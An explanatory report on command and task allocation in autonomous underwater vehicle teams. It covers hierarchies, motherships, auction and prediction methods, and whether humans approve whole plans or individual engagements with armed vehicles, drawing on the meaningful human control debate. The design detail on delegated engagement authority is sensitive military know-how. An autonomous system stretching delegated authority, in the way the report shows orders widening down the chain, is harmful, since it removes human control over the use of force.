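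*Goby-Acomms version 2*, by Schneider and Schmidt, describes a later version of the message system. In a June 2012 trial, the system carried control messages from a ship to a moored sonar beyond acoustic range, by way of satellite links, a shore station and an uncrewed surface craft. The relays passed the messages on without making decisions, so they added no level of authority. Because minutes can pass between messages, the software does not split one message across several transmissions. An order and any conditions attached to it must therefore fit in one transmission, often of 32 bytes, unless people have loaded the conditions beforehand.

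### A vehicle that collects orders and delegates them

In *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulate a "master" vehicle that directs a team of its own, which the Singapore and MIT vehicles did not do. The master rises close to the surface, where it can use radio, and receives a task from a base station on shore, typically the centre, length and width of a rectangle to search. It then dives, chooses which vehicles will take part, and sends them instructions by sound.

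The two levels work on different timescales. The master chooses a group for each task, based on factors such as the vehicles' positions and remaining energy, and the group normally stays the same until the task ends. Each chosen vehicle repeatedly sets its own speed, direction and transmission power from its own observations. When the vehicles finish searching, they send their results to the master.

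Both levels use reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices through trial and error against a score. The score reflects the search, energy use, and the risk that a hidden listener detects the team's signals. Secrecy weakens communication, because a vehicle that transmits quietly may be harder for the master to hear. Learned choices are also harder for an operator to check in advance than STARFISH's written if-then rules.

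The shore station specifies an area, and the vehicles decide how to search it. In the simulation, the vehicles search circles that must not overlap. Four vehicles searching circles with a radius of 200 metres inside a one-kilometre square would cover about half of it. Someone on shore who ordered a search of the square might reasonably expect more. The shore station also doesn't choose which vehicles go, so if they differ in equipment or permissions, the order must include those limits or the master must already know them.

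### Motherships

A mothership carries smaller vehicles and releases them near where they will work. In 2026 the US Navy chose the Dive-XL, an uncrewed submarine from the defence company Anduril, for its Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform (CAMP) project. New Atlas' *US Navy picks robot sub "mothership" to unleash underwater drone swarms* reports that the project aims to quickly develop underwater motherships that can deploy smaller vehicles and torpedoes. The Dive-XL has a range of about 3,700 kilometres and has spent 100 hours submerged within ten days. It can release Anduril's Copperhead vehicles and Seabed Sentry monitoring robots, and the company planned a long demonstration within four months of the announcement.

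New Atlas describes what the Dive-XL can launch but not whether it would command those vehicles afterwards. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens if the mothership is lost. The answer depends on what it was doing for the smaller vehicles.

If a lost mothership only transported its vehicles, their orders are unchanged. If it also relayed messages, the vehicles are out of contact until they find another relay, but the people ashore can still command them in principle. If it assigned their tasks, the same questions of succession and permission arise as when followers lose their leader, although a nearby ship might also take over. The situation is worse if the mothership was crewed and the only person who could approve the next step was on board. Someone else then needs both the authority to approve it and a working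 link to the vehicles.

A small vehicle carried to the site by a mothership may also lack the battery to get home. A standing order to return to base would then be useless, so the plan would need a meeting point within reach, or an instruction to surface or settle on the seabed and wait.

### One order, five steps down

The six-vehicle mission can show how an order changes as it passes down the levels. Suppose the coordinator directs the armed vehicle and one searcher, and that searcher, as section leader, directs the other three. In hour 2, before losing contact, the operator asks for a look at an object in cell 47 of the search grid.

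| Who passes it on | The order at this point | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Inspect the object in cell 47 once, from at least 300 metres away, by hour 12 | |
| Ship's software, to the coordinator | Inspect cell 47 by hour 12 | Wider: the message has no field for distance or number of visits |
| Coordinator, to the section leader | Inspect cell 47 by hour 10 | Narrower: the coordinator keeps two hours for the results to come back |
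| Section leader, to two searchers | Inspect cell 47 by hour 10 and follow the object if it moves | Wider: a second vehicle and a new task |
| Backseat computer in each searcher | Pass the object at 150 metres | Wider: the sonar works better close up |
| Frontseat computer | Heading 140°, depth 40 metres, 1.5 metres a second | Only the movement is left |

The operator asked for one distant look, and two vehicles are now following the object at half the permitted distance. Each step had a technical reason, and no program broke a rule it had been given. The order widened because either a condition did not fit into the message or a lower level had to decide what "inspect" meant. The operator also never mentioned following the object, which is an engagement-related action.

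Designers could prevent most of this before launch. They could define "inspect" in every vehicle as a single visit from at least 300 metres unless the operator orders otherwise, so that the limit still applies when a short message omits it. They could also make following an object a separate task with its own permission. Narrowing would still occasionally cause problems, since a searcher that arrives at hour 11 would turn back even though the operator would have accepted its result.

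### No level may grant more than it holds

No level may grant more authority than it holds, so each level can add limits to an order but not remove them. A coordinator with permission to search the whole rectangle for 24 hours can let the section leader search the southern half until hour 12, but cannot let it search outside the rectangle or continue into hour 25. Property law has a similar principle, that nobody can sell what they do not own.

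For places, times and kinds of action, the permission passed down must fit within the permission held above. Permissions with a number attached must be divided, so that the amounts passed down plus the amount kept do not exceed the original number. For example, if the plan allows one surfacing every six hours, the coordinator cannot give that surfacing to both the section leader and the armed vehicle.

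Each vehicle can also enforce part of the rule by carrying the operator's limits and refusing any order that exceeds them, so even a captured coordinator could not send a searcher outside the rectangle. STARFISH's separate geofence check works similarly. The Safety Officer can stop the vehicle without the Captain, but this does not break the rule because the designers gave it that power directly.

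To test the rule, suppose the section leader loses contact with the coordinator in hour 8. The leader has permission to search the southern half until hour 12 and to send one vehicle to the surface between hours 6 and 12. In hour 9, one of its searchers detects the object from the original mission, which might belong to the class that the armed vehicle is allowed to engage in the north.

The section leader can send a second searcher for a better look if its search permission covers this. If the object moves north, the searchers have to stop at the line, even though the coordinator could have let them cross. The section leader cannot call the armed vehicle south either, because it never had authority over that vehicle. Whether the section leader may keep tracking the object within the southern half is as unclear as it was in the operator's plan. The rule cannot resolve this, but it does prevent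 the section leader from having a permission to track that the coordinator lacked.

The section leader's permission expires at hour 12. The leader might calculate, probably correctly, that the coordinator would have renewed it, but that prediction does not extend the permission. The original grant therefore has to include a way out, such as a route to a meeting point that the searchers may still use after hour 12. Otherwise, they would break the rule by leaving.

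The expiry time also helps the coordinator. While it is out of contact with the section leader, it must treat the leader's permission to surface as used, so it cannot give that permission to another vehicle. After hour 12 it can safely issue the next permission, as long as the vehicles' clocks agree closely enough. By MIT's formula, an expiry hour from 0 to 23 would add only 5 bits to an order.

The drawback is that a section out of contact can do less and less as its permissions expire. Operators could avoid this by granting every permission until the end of the mission and letting each level pass them all on in full. The rule allows that, but a section leader could then do almost anything the coordinator could, and losing contact would no longer reduce the leader's authority.

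## Peer-to-peer teams: tasks settled among equals

A peer-to-peer team has no coordinator that can fail or be taken over. Each vehicle applies the same allocation rule to the information it has, then starts the tasks the rule assigns it. If all the vehicles had identical information, they would divide the tasks the same way. Underwater they rarely have identical information, so the designer has to choose how much the vehicles send each other and what they do when messages are lost.

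The vehicles could exchange everything they have observed and then each work out the whole division of tasks, but that takes more data than an acoustic link can usually carry. An auction needs much less, because the vehicles exchange only bids.

### Bidding without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which many later methods extend. A bundle is the set of tasks that one vehicle holds. Each vehicle also keeps a table with the highest bid so far for every task and the number of the vehicle that made it. The auction repeats four steps:

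1. Each vehicle scores the tasks. A task's score is the number of points it would add to the vehicle's total, given the tasks it already holds.
2. It bids on the task with the highest score, provided that score beats the bid in its table. It keeps adding tasks until its bundle is full or it cannot beat any more bids.
3. It broadcasts its table to the vehicles within range.
4. If another vehicle has made a higher bid for one of its tasks, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards.

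A vehicle that loses a task in the auction must also give up its later tasks, because their scores assumed that it would do the lost one. It then bids again, and the auction ends when the bid tables stop changing.

*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) sets out two guarantees for the method. The auction ends within N × D rounds, where N is the number of tasks to assign and D is the largest number of hops a message needs between any two vehicles. The total score is at least half of the best possible. Both guarantees require a scoring method in which holding one task never makes another more valuable to a vehicle.

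That condition rules out some natural scoring methods. Suppose two objects lie 100 metres apart, 3 kilometres from a vehicle. If each is worth 100 points minus 20 for every kilometre it adds to the route, the first scores 40 and the second scores 98, which breaks the condition. If the vehicle instead loses points for the total distance travelled to reach each object, the scores are 40 and 38.

The proof that the auction ends also assumes that the vehicles exchange tables in step, over a network that stays connected and doesn't change. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2013) extends a version of the auction to vehicles that don't communicate in step. The tables are small. A table for nine tasks and six vehicles exactly fills a 30-byte message on the Utah fleet's link, with one byte for each task's bid, one for its bidder and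 a two-byte time stamp for each vehicle.

### Three vehicles, three tasks

In one example, three vehicles from the six-vehicle mission are on a line running east. Vehicles 1 and 3, both searchers, are at 1.5 and 6 kilometres, and vehicle 2, the armed vehicle, is at 3 kilometres. Task A is to search a gap at 0 kilometres, task B is to take a second look at an object at 2.5 kilometres, and task C is to search another gap at 5.5 kilometres. The acoustic link reaches 3.5 kilometres, so vehicles 1 and 3 can exchange tables only through vehicle 2.

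Each task is worth 100 points, minus 2 for every 100 metres the vehicle travels before reaching it. A vehicle may hold two tasks. If each vehicle went straight to a task, the scores would be:

| | A (search gap) | B (second look) | C (search gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| Vehicle 2 (armed) | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Vehicle 3 | below 0 | 30 | 90 |

Vehicle 1 bids 80 for B. It then bids only 30 for A, because it would have travelled 3.5 kilometres by the time it got there from B. The auction continues as follows:

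| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 (armed) | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in round 1 | B for 80, A for 30 | B for 90, A for 40 | C for 90, B for 30 |
| After sharing tables | Gives up both | Keeps both | Gives up B |
| Bids in round 2 | A for 70 | B for 90, A for 40 | C for 90 |
| After sharing tables | Keeps A | Gives up A | Keeps C |

In round 2, vehicle 1 no longer has to go to B first, so it can offer 70 for A and outbid vehicle 2. The total is 250 points, the best possible. At four seconds a message, each round takes 12 seconds.

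If vehicle 2 misses the message with vehicle 1's bid of 70, its table still lists its own 40 as the highest bid for A, so it keeps the task. Vehicle 1 receives vehicle 2's bid of 40, which is lower than its own, and also keeps A. Both vehicles then hold the same task, even though both applied the rule correctly.

If the vehicles keep exchanging tables, the next message corrects the conflict over A 12 seconds later. Links off Florida failed for tens of minutes at a time. If this link fails for 40 minutes, both vehicles go to A, and each one's log shows a winning bid. Vehicle 1 arrives after about 17 minutes at 1.5 metres a second. Vehicle 2 looks at the object first and arrives after about 33 minutes, having travelled the last 2.5 kilometres unnecessarily.

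Two 2020 studies, neither specific to underwater vehicles, compared task-allocation methods under unreliable communication. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge simulated auctions over poor links, and Nayak and colleagues tested five decentralised methods, including versions of Choi's, under three models of message loss. Later research has addressed the problem only in part. In 2025, Sao and colleagues still listed lost packets as future work, while a 2026 underwater simulation limits the vehicles' range and lets them broadcast without confirmation.

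### Predicting a silent vehicle

Bidding does not work for a vehicle that receives no messages for 40 minutes. *The Design and Implementation of A Multi-Agent Architecture to Increase Coordination Efficiency* (Sotzing, 2009), a doctoral thesis at Heriot-Watt University, describes DELPHÍS, a system that uses predictions to fill such gaps in communication.

All the vehicles start with the same mission plan, which divides the mission into goals. To choose its next goal, a vehicle lists the available ones, then removes any that another vehicle is working on and any that need equipment it lacks. It then takes the closest of the highest-priority goals that remain.

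From time to time, each vehicle broadcasts its position, its current goal, every goal it has recorded as complete and any new targets. It does not wait for confirmation. Each message contains the whole history, so one is enough to bring a vehicle up to date after a long silence, but the messages keep growing. In the format that Sotzing used for simulation, the fixed fields take about 15 bytes, so a 30-byte message would be full after about 15 completed goals, with no room for targets.

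If a vehicle stays silent for longer than a set time, the others estimate its position from its last report and average speed. If it should have reached its goal by then, they mark the goal as complete but flag this as a prediction. Because all the vehicles use the same rule to select goals, the others can then predict the silent vehicle's next goal by running that rule on its data. When contact returns, real reports replace the predictions.

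Two vehicles may still find that they are pursuing the same goal. Each then works out which of them is better placed, and the other chooses a goal again. They should reach the same answer unless they are exactly the same distance from the goal, which Sotzing had never seen happen.

Prediction reduces duplicated work but risks leaving some work undone. In the example above, while vehicle 2 heads for the object, its software would predict that vehicle 1 is going to A, the closest goal left for vehicle 1. Vehicle 2 would therefore not choose A next, which would prevent the duplicate trip. But if vehicle 1 had broken down, vehicle 2 would mark A as complete about 17 minutes later, although no vehicle had searched it.

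The same risk applies to goals that depend on each other. In one of Sotzing's examples, the vehicles may cross a minefield only after they have cleared it. A designer must decide whether vehicles may start the next goal when the previous one is only predicted to be complete. This is probably acceptable in a lake survey, but it should not be allowed in a minefield.

Sotzing compared DELPHÍS with the "stoplight" scheme, which he considered the state of the art for teams of underwater vehicles. Each vehicle in that scheme follows a script and stops at set points to exchange information with the others. He simulated mine-hunting and pipeline-tracking missions over links of varying quality and measured duplicated work, missed goals, targets found and time. DELPHÍS coordinated the vehicles more efficiently and kept working when communication was poor.

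The stoplight scheme is a fairly weak baseline under those conditions, because it makes vehicles wait for messages that may never come. Sotzing also tested DELPHÍS in the water, first with a real vehicle and a simulated partner, then with several real vehicles of different types. These included a REMUS and Nessie III, which Heriot-Watt's laboratory had built for a student competition. The trials showed that the method runs on real vehicles, but the systematic comparison comes from the simulations.

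### Fewer messages, no confirmations and no fixed roles

In Choi's method, every vehicle broadcasts in every round, even if its table hasn't changed. Sao and colleagues let a vehicle broadcast only when a bid or a winner in its table changes. They simulated 5 to 50 aerial drones in a 100-metre square, with a range of 10 metres and 100 runs for each setting. The drones sent up to 52 per cent fewer messages when each could hold one task, 48 per cent fewer with two tasks and 45 per cent fewer with three. On average they travelled as far as drones using the original method.

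When vehicles send fewer messages, each one matters more. In the example with three vehicles, vehicle 1 would send its bid of 70 in round 2, and again in round 3 after receiving news of vehicle 3's bid through vehicle 2. It would then stop sending because its table would no longer change. If vehicle 2 missed both messages, its own table would stay uncorrected until vehicle 1's changed again. The savings come from a setting where messages arrive, so it would be premature to expect them on an acoustic link.

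Vehicles can also divide sites among themselves without bidding. In *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms* (Thota, Paine and Bizyaeva, 2026), each vehicle has a number, called an opinion, for every site. The number falls with the vehicle's distance from the site and also depends on the numbers that other vehicles broadcast. A calculation then raises the leading site's number and lowers the others, and the vehicle moves toward the leading site.

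One setting, called the social coupling, determines how the vehicles affect each other. If it is strongly negative, interest from other vehicles makes a site less attractive and the team spreads out. If it is strongly positive, the whole team gathers at one site. When ten vehicles started from the same positions and only this setting changed, the team went from occupying ten separate sites, to forming smaller groups, to gathering at a single site.

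In an October 2026 simulation, Thota and colleagues placed ten underwater vehicles and ten sites in a 6-kilometre square. Each vehicle broadcast every 30 seconds over a range of 3.5 kilometres, without confirmation or repeats of lost messages. In all three trials, the vehicles ended up at ten different sites. Their assignments required 4.5 to 16 per cent more travel than the best possible assignment, which the researchers found with the Hungarian algorithm.

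Three trials with the same sites are limited evidence, but the design suits a poor link. A vehicle limited to 1 metre a second moves at most 30 metres between broadcasts, so it has many chances to receive news before it arrives. However, when Thota and colleagues simulated a network with fewer links, the team did not spread to all ten sites at any coupling they tried. The 30-second broadcast interval would also be hard to match on the Utah link, where ten vehicles taking four-second turns would need 40 seconds.

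In *Task-Semantic Graph-Driven Distributed Agent Networking for Underwater Target Tracking* (May 2026), Zhu, Han and colleagues simulated four vehicles that follow a moving target without preset leaders or followers. Each vehicle compares its tracking error with the average of its neighbours' errors. If its error is smaller and it has a good enough view of the target, it gets a "primary-tracking" marker. The marker is one input to software that learned by trial and error how to move the vehicle.

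In the standard test, the vehicles stayed an average of 12 metres from the target and never lost it. With MAPPO, an established learning method that Zhu and colleagues built on, they averaged 185 metres and lost the target in about 5 per cent of steps. The researchers plan field tests.

More than one vehicle can have the marker at once. Suppose the four tracking errors are 10, 20, 60 and 70 metres. The second vehicle's error is well below its neighbours' average of about 47 metres, so it could have the marker at the same time as the first. Tracking a target is an engagement-related action, and an investigator who asked which vehicle had the job might find two, or a different one from minute to minute. Learned software like this is also hard to check in advance.

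### What a person can approve

In the auction, each vehicle computed its own bids, and comparing those bids determined that the armed vehicle would look at the object. No single vehicle made that decision, so an operator has no decision-maker to approve beforehand, as they would with a leader. The operator can instead approve the allocation rule, including its scores and limits, which is a form of plan approval.

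The scores contain judgements that an operator might want to make personally. In the example, a second look at a possible target scores the same as searching a gap. In the simulation by Thota and colleagues, a single number determines whether ten vehicles spread out or converge, so an operator who approved the method without also approving that number would decide very little.

Sotzing describes a lock that makes a vehicle finish all of a group's goals once it has started one, and suggests it for "goto mine" and "destroy mine". An operator who approves this lock also approves that whichever vehicle gets "goto mine" will destroy the mine. Unless the plan requires separate approval before "destroy mine", an assignment based on distance could lead directly to the use of explosives.

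### Can the approver foresee the assignment?

An operator in port does not have the exact positions that let anyone work out the example by hand. If the object is 300 metres further west, vehicle 1 outbids vehicle 2 for B, by 86 to 84. It also wins A, by 42 to 40, because it can continue there from the object. Vehicle 1 then has two tasks and the armed vehicle has none.

That outcome scores 218 points, although giving one task to each vehicle would score 244. The score is well above the guaranteed minimum of half the best score, but an operator would probably not have expected the outcome. The change happens once the object is more than 250 metres west of its original position. On the Charles River, one vehicle's unaided position estimate drifted by 210 metres in a mission of about an hour, and the six-vehicle team has been out for nine hours.

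The operator can work out the odds instead. If the object could be anywhere along the 6-kilometre line and everything else stayed the same, the armed vehicle would take the second look whenever the object lay between 2.25 and 4.5 kilometres, which is three-eighths of the line. For a real mission, the operator could run thousands of simulations before launch, as Thota and colleagues did with 5,000 for each of several settings. The simulations would show that the armed vehicle may often approach an object, but they could not predict what will happen in hour 9.

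It is much easier to foresee what a rule will never assign. Suppose the operator bars the armed vehicle, vehicle 2, from second looks. Vehicle 1 then gets B for 80, vehicle 2 gets A for 40 and vehicle 3 gets C for 90. The total falls from 250 to 210, but vehicle 2 will never get B, wherever the object is. It could still pass close to the object on its way to A, so the operator would need a separate limit on where it may go.

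A penalty gives less certainty than a ban. If the armed vehicle loses 20 points on B, vehicle 1 wins the original auction by 80 to 70. If the object is 500 metres further east, the armed vehicle wins by 80 to 70 despite the penalty. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints*, a 2010 paper by Choi, Whitten and How, builds both approaches into CBBA for teams whose rules of engagement require certain kinds of cooperation. Preferences change the scores, and vehicles drop tasks that would break strict requirements. An operator should check which approach each limit uses, because the two can produce the same assignments in most tests.

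Lost messages affect some limits more than others. Each vehicle can enforce a ban on second looks by itself, so the ban holds even when the team is out of contact. A limit such as "only one vehicle may go to A" depends on the vehicles' tables agreeing, and losing the bid of 70 was enough to break it. A team that splits into two groups can also use the same approval twice, as a team with two leaders can. An operator who needs a one-vehicle limit to hold can reserve the task for a particular vehicle before launch, but then no other vehicle can take over if that one fails.

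## Approving the team's plan or approving each vehicle's act

An approval specifies which vehicle may act, what it may do, to which object, where, and until when. In act approval, a human sets a single value for each of these shortly before the action. For example, vehicle 3 may pass object 14 once, in cell 47, within the next twenty minutes. In plan approval, a human sets ranges before launch. For example, any searcher may inspect any object in the rectangle for 24 hours. The plan then covers every action within those ranges, including some the human never considered.

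Plan approval and act approval differ mainly in what the human knows. When the operator of the six-vehicle mission approved the plan in hour 0, nobody knew about the object that a searcher would detect in hour 9. The operator approved a description that the object might or might not fit. Act approval requires a human to know about this particular object and agree to this particular action.

"Shortly before" has no fixed length, because some facts go out of date faster than others. An answer about a wreck on the seabed may still be good the next day, but an object moving at 2 metres a second can be more than 7 kilometres away after an hour.

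### Approvals between the two

Many permissions specify some details narrowly and leave others open. For example, a human can approve a class of target and leave the software to recognise it. How much the human has then decided depends on how common the class is. Suppose the team comes across 200 objects, 2 of which belong to the class, and the software recognises 90 per cent of those but also mislabels 5 per cent of the rest as targets. On average, it will label about 12 objects as targets, and fewer than 2 of those labels will be right. An operator who knew only the 90 per cent figure would have approved something very different from what they intended.

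A human can also approve an area and a time. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes tests of Perdix, a group of 103 small drones released from military aircraft. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones worked out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to get used to approving a box of airspace instead. Like STARFISH's geofence, a box limits only where the vehicles act.

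Approving types of task, such as searching and inspecting but not following, requires exact definitions, which the order to inspect cell 47 lacked. For example, a searcher that makes another pass because the object has moved 200 metres could be inspecting it again or starting to follow it.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also describe a human who picks the target and authorises the whole group to attack it, while the robots use parameters such as distance and payload to decide which of them will attack. This is close to act approval because only the choice of vehicle is left to the robots, but the human has not approved any particular vehicle's action.

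Finally, the plan can list steps that require a vehicle to surface and get a human's answer before the team proceeds. The team does everything else under plan approval. If the vehicle needs 15 minutes to come up, 10 to get the answer and 15 to return, it is away for 40 minutes. Another vehicle could watch the object meanwhile, but that is tracking, an engagement-related action that may also be on the list.

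The plan also has to define what a vehicle should do when it gets no reply. In 2019 the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, wrote a mission for a drone or surface craft that looks for a sailor overboard. If an unexpected problem ends the mission, the craft halts and waits for further orders. That is reasonable above water, where orders can reach it. A submerged vehicle could wait until its battery ran out, so its plan needs a time limit after which it treats a lack of reply as a refusal.

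### Meaningful human control

Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 has promoted since 2013. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) traces the phrase to two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" as a sign that governments still have to define the control they want.

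Roff and Moyes's account of human control has four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the surroundings. A human must act in time and still be able to intervene. People must answer for what happens. Roff and Moyes allow "in time" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept that another system may intervene. A vehicle that stops itself at a boundary could therefore supply part of the control. However, they also require a human to start the technology while the information about its surroundings is still relevant, which is hard to achieve on a 24-hour mission.

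Roff and Moyes apply this requirement to each attack. A weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it, and general orders from a senior commander are not enough. They concede that nobody has fixed the practical limits of an attack, which may involve several uses of force against several objects. If all the force used across a whole area in a day counted as one attack, approving the plan would satisfy the rule. They want to prevent this because the commander knows less about each part of an attack as it gets wider.

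Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, adapt a scale with five levels:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, but a human can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand.

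Levels 3 and 4 look similar while the communication link works. If the link fails, a level 3 weapon cannot attack, but a level 4 weapon operates as if it were at level 5. An underwater team that a human supervises with a right of veto is therefore fully autonomous whenever it is out of contact.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think one rule for all weapons would be either too loose or too strict. They propose levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions that states agree on. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people identified and mapped beforehand, and level 4 for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles. They never accept level 5. They treat swarming as a reason for more human control because it makes behaviour harder to predict.

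Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find the debate over human control too focused on the last decision before an attack, because many people shape that decision in military practice. For example, an analyst who puts one target forward and drops the others limits the commander's choices. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also argue that human control has to shift toward the swarm as a whole as it grows, because nobody can direct hundreds of robots individually. That argument is weaker for six underwater vehicles, since one person could keep track of them if the communication link allowed it.

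### The argument for plan approval

The argument for plan approval has three premises: the human understands the plan, the software keeps to it, and nothing that matters changes between the approval and the action. If all three hold, the team is carrying out a decision that a human made earlier.

Approving a plan gives a commander more time to understand the decision than approving each act does. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares plan approval to an advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" before deployment, with experts to consult and no pressure to answer quickly. Devitt argues that people reason better this way than during an operation that runs much faster or much slower than human attention can follow.

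In one of Devitt's examples, slow undersea surveillance, the commander would first watch a simulation of the mission that runs faster than real life. At 60 times normal speed, a 24-hour mission takes 24 minutes, so a person could watch ten versions in an afternoon. Devitt proposes a method for reaching a directive but does not set out the legal or ethical requirements that any particular directive would have to meet.

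The medical comparison is weaker when it comes to applying the directive. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive affects other people. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that a patient's directive doesn't fit the case, but a vehicle has only the options that people wrote into its software. The comparison therefore supports deciding slowly and in advance, but it is a poor argument for letting a machine interpret the directive.

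A team is also harder to understand than a single vehicle. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how rules for individual robots produce the behaviour of the group. A supporter of plan approval can reply that the operator only needs to understand the plan's limits, such as the ban on second looks by the armed vehicle. That seems enough for a search, since most of what can happen inside the limits is harmless. It isn't enough for an engagement, because the operator would also be approving every use of the weapon that the limits allow.

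### Writing limits that software can keep

The most developed work on whether software will keep to a plan comes from the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) argue that humans can supervise robots ethically without constant communication, but that the mission orders must include constraints, such as forbidden zones, time limits and permissions a vehicle needs before starting a task.

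In their method, a mission is a set of goals, and each goal can end in one of three ways: success, failure or constraint. "Constraint" means that continuing would have broken a limit, that time ran out, or that the vehicle could not tell whether it had succeeded. For each ending, the orders name the next goal, so the vehicle never has to invent one. One of the six-vehicle team's searchers could have these orders:

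| Goal | Constraints | After success | After failure | After a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the southern half | Stay inside the rectangle; stop at hour 12 | Object found: goal 2 | Nothing found: goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 2. Inspect the object once | Stay at least 300 metres away | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Surface and ask whether to follow it | Wait no more than 30 minutes | Yes: goal 4 | No: goal 5 | No answer: goal 5 |
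| 4. Follow the object | Have a yes that is less than an hour old | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the meeting point | Keep clear of shipping lanes | End | Surface and end | Surface and end |

Each constraint needs a value the vehicle can measure. "Keep a safe distance" would not work, but "keep at least 300 metres away" would, provided the vehicle could estimate the distance. In the school's example, a vehicle must stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

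People and software then check the orders. One program confirms that they are complete and in the right format. Another compares them with an ontology, a machine-readable description of how goals, permissions, limits and vehicle abilities relate. This check should reject goal 2 for a vehicle that cannot measure distance. A person can also act as the vehicle, typing "success", "failure" or "constraint" after each goal to see where the mission goes next. The orders above can unfold in 27 ways, so a careful operator could try all of them before launch. Loops could make the number of ways endless, so the school's engineers don't allow them at this level. Brutzman and Blais (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describe the aim as confidence that distant vehicles will do what people tell them and will not do what people forbid.

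The method is less reassuring for a team. Four searchers with these orders could produce 27⁴, or 531,441, combinations. Checking the 27 would be enough if the searchers never affected each other, but vehicles that take over each other's tasks do. An auction that restarts whenever the situation changes is also the kind of loop that the method excludes. The operator can still use the method to check each vehicle's limits, but not everything the team might do within them.

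These limits can fail if measurements are wrong, just as a boundary on a map can. The software can check that a target "belongs to the approved class" only by reading the label the software itself assigned. The evidence from sea trials is also limited. The school ran two of its own underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, in the open ocean, but with earlier software that had no "constraint" ending. The school's published examples of constraints are simulations.

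### What changes while the team is away

The premise that nothing important changes is the hardest to defend. Between hour 0 and hour 9, a fishing boat may enter the rectangle, the government may agree to a ceasefire, or the operator may learn that a research institute's vehicle looks just like the approved class on sonar. If the chance of such a change is 2 per cent in any hour, the chance that at least one has occurred is about 17 per cent by hour 9 and 38 per cent by hour 24.

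The plan can include instructions for some changes, such as stopping if the vehicles hear a vessel nearby, and the school's example includes a limit of this kind. But somebody has to think of the change beforehand, and the vehicles have to be able to detect it, which they cannot do with a ceasefire.

The operator also cannot withdraw the approval in hour 5 if the team is out of contact, whereas a conscious patient can withdraw a directive by telling a nurse. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a project page, vehicles must comply with their commander's intent throughout their deployment, even when it is long and distant. Without contact, they can comply only with the commander's intent at launch.

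A shorter approval reduces the risk. If it expires after six hours, the chance of a relevant change during any one approval falls to about 11 per cent, but a vehicle has to surface or find a relay three times in a 24-hour mission to renew it. An operator might reasonably skip the renewals for a survey. But even 11 per cent is a lot when the approval is for using a weapon, and a change is probably much more likely to make an engagement wrong than a survey.

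### The argument for act approval

Supporters of act approval also assume that only judgement at the time can weigh the case, that the link carries enough information to judge by, and that the human really judges.

The first is strong for targets that turn up during a mission. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that planning doesn't help with unplanned targets, which is especially worrying where civilians are present. The object in hour 9 is an unplanned target, and a person who saw it could ask what else is nearby, whether it behaves like a research vehicle, and whether anything justifies acting today.

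The exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini allow suggest that some cases need less judgement at the time. A mapped object on the seabed, for example, will probably be the same tomorrow. Devitt adds that people are poor at watching something that hardly changes, such as a vehicle crossing deep water at a few knots. After twenty hours of watching, a person may judge worse than they did in port. The navy could avoid this by calling someone only when a vehicle needs a decision. That person would be rested but would need the background sent over the link.

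#### What the link can carry

On the Utah fleet's link of 30 bytes every 4 seconds, the answer is cheap and the evidence is expensive:

| Message | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 byte | 4 seconds |
| The searcher's label, position and confidence score | 16 bytes | 4 seconds |
| A small cut-out from a sonar image | 2 kilobytes | about 4½ minutes |
| A sonar image | 20 kilobytes | about 44 minutes |

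The last figure assumes that no message gets lost. If one in four is lost and has to be resent, the image takes about 59 minutes. The other vehicles would also have to stay silent while the image is being sent, and the Utah fleet uses the same link to prevent collisions. If the image got only every second slot, it would take an hour and a half. An object moving at 2 metres a second would travel more than 5 kilometres in the first 44 minutes, so the human would be judging a picture of where it used to be.

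The cut-out is much quicker, but the software has to choose which 2 kilobytes to send. If it picks the part that most resembles the approved class, it may leave out the fishing net beside the object. Designers could reduce this risk by fixing the format before launch, for example with a coarse picture of the whole scene next to a sharp one of the object.

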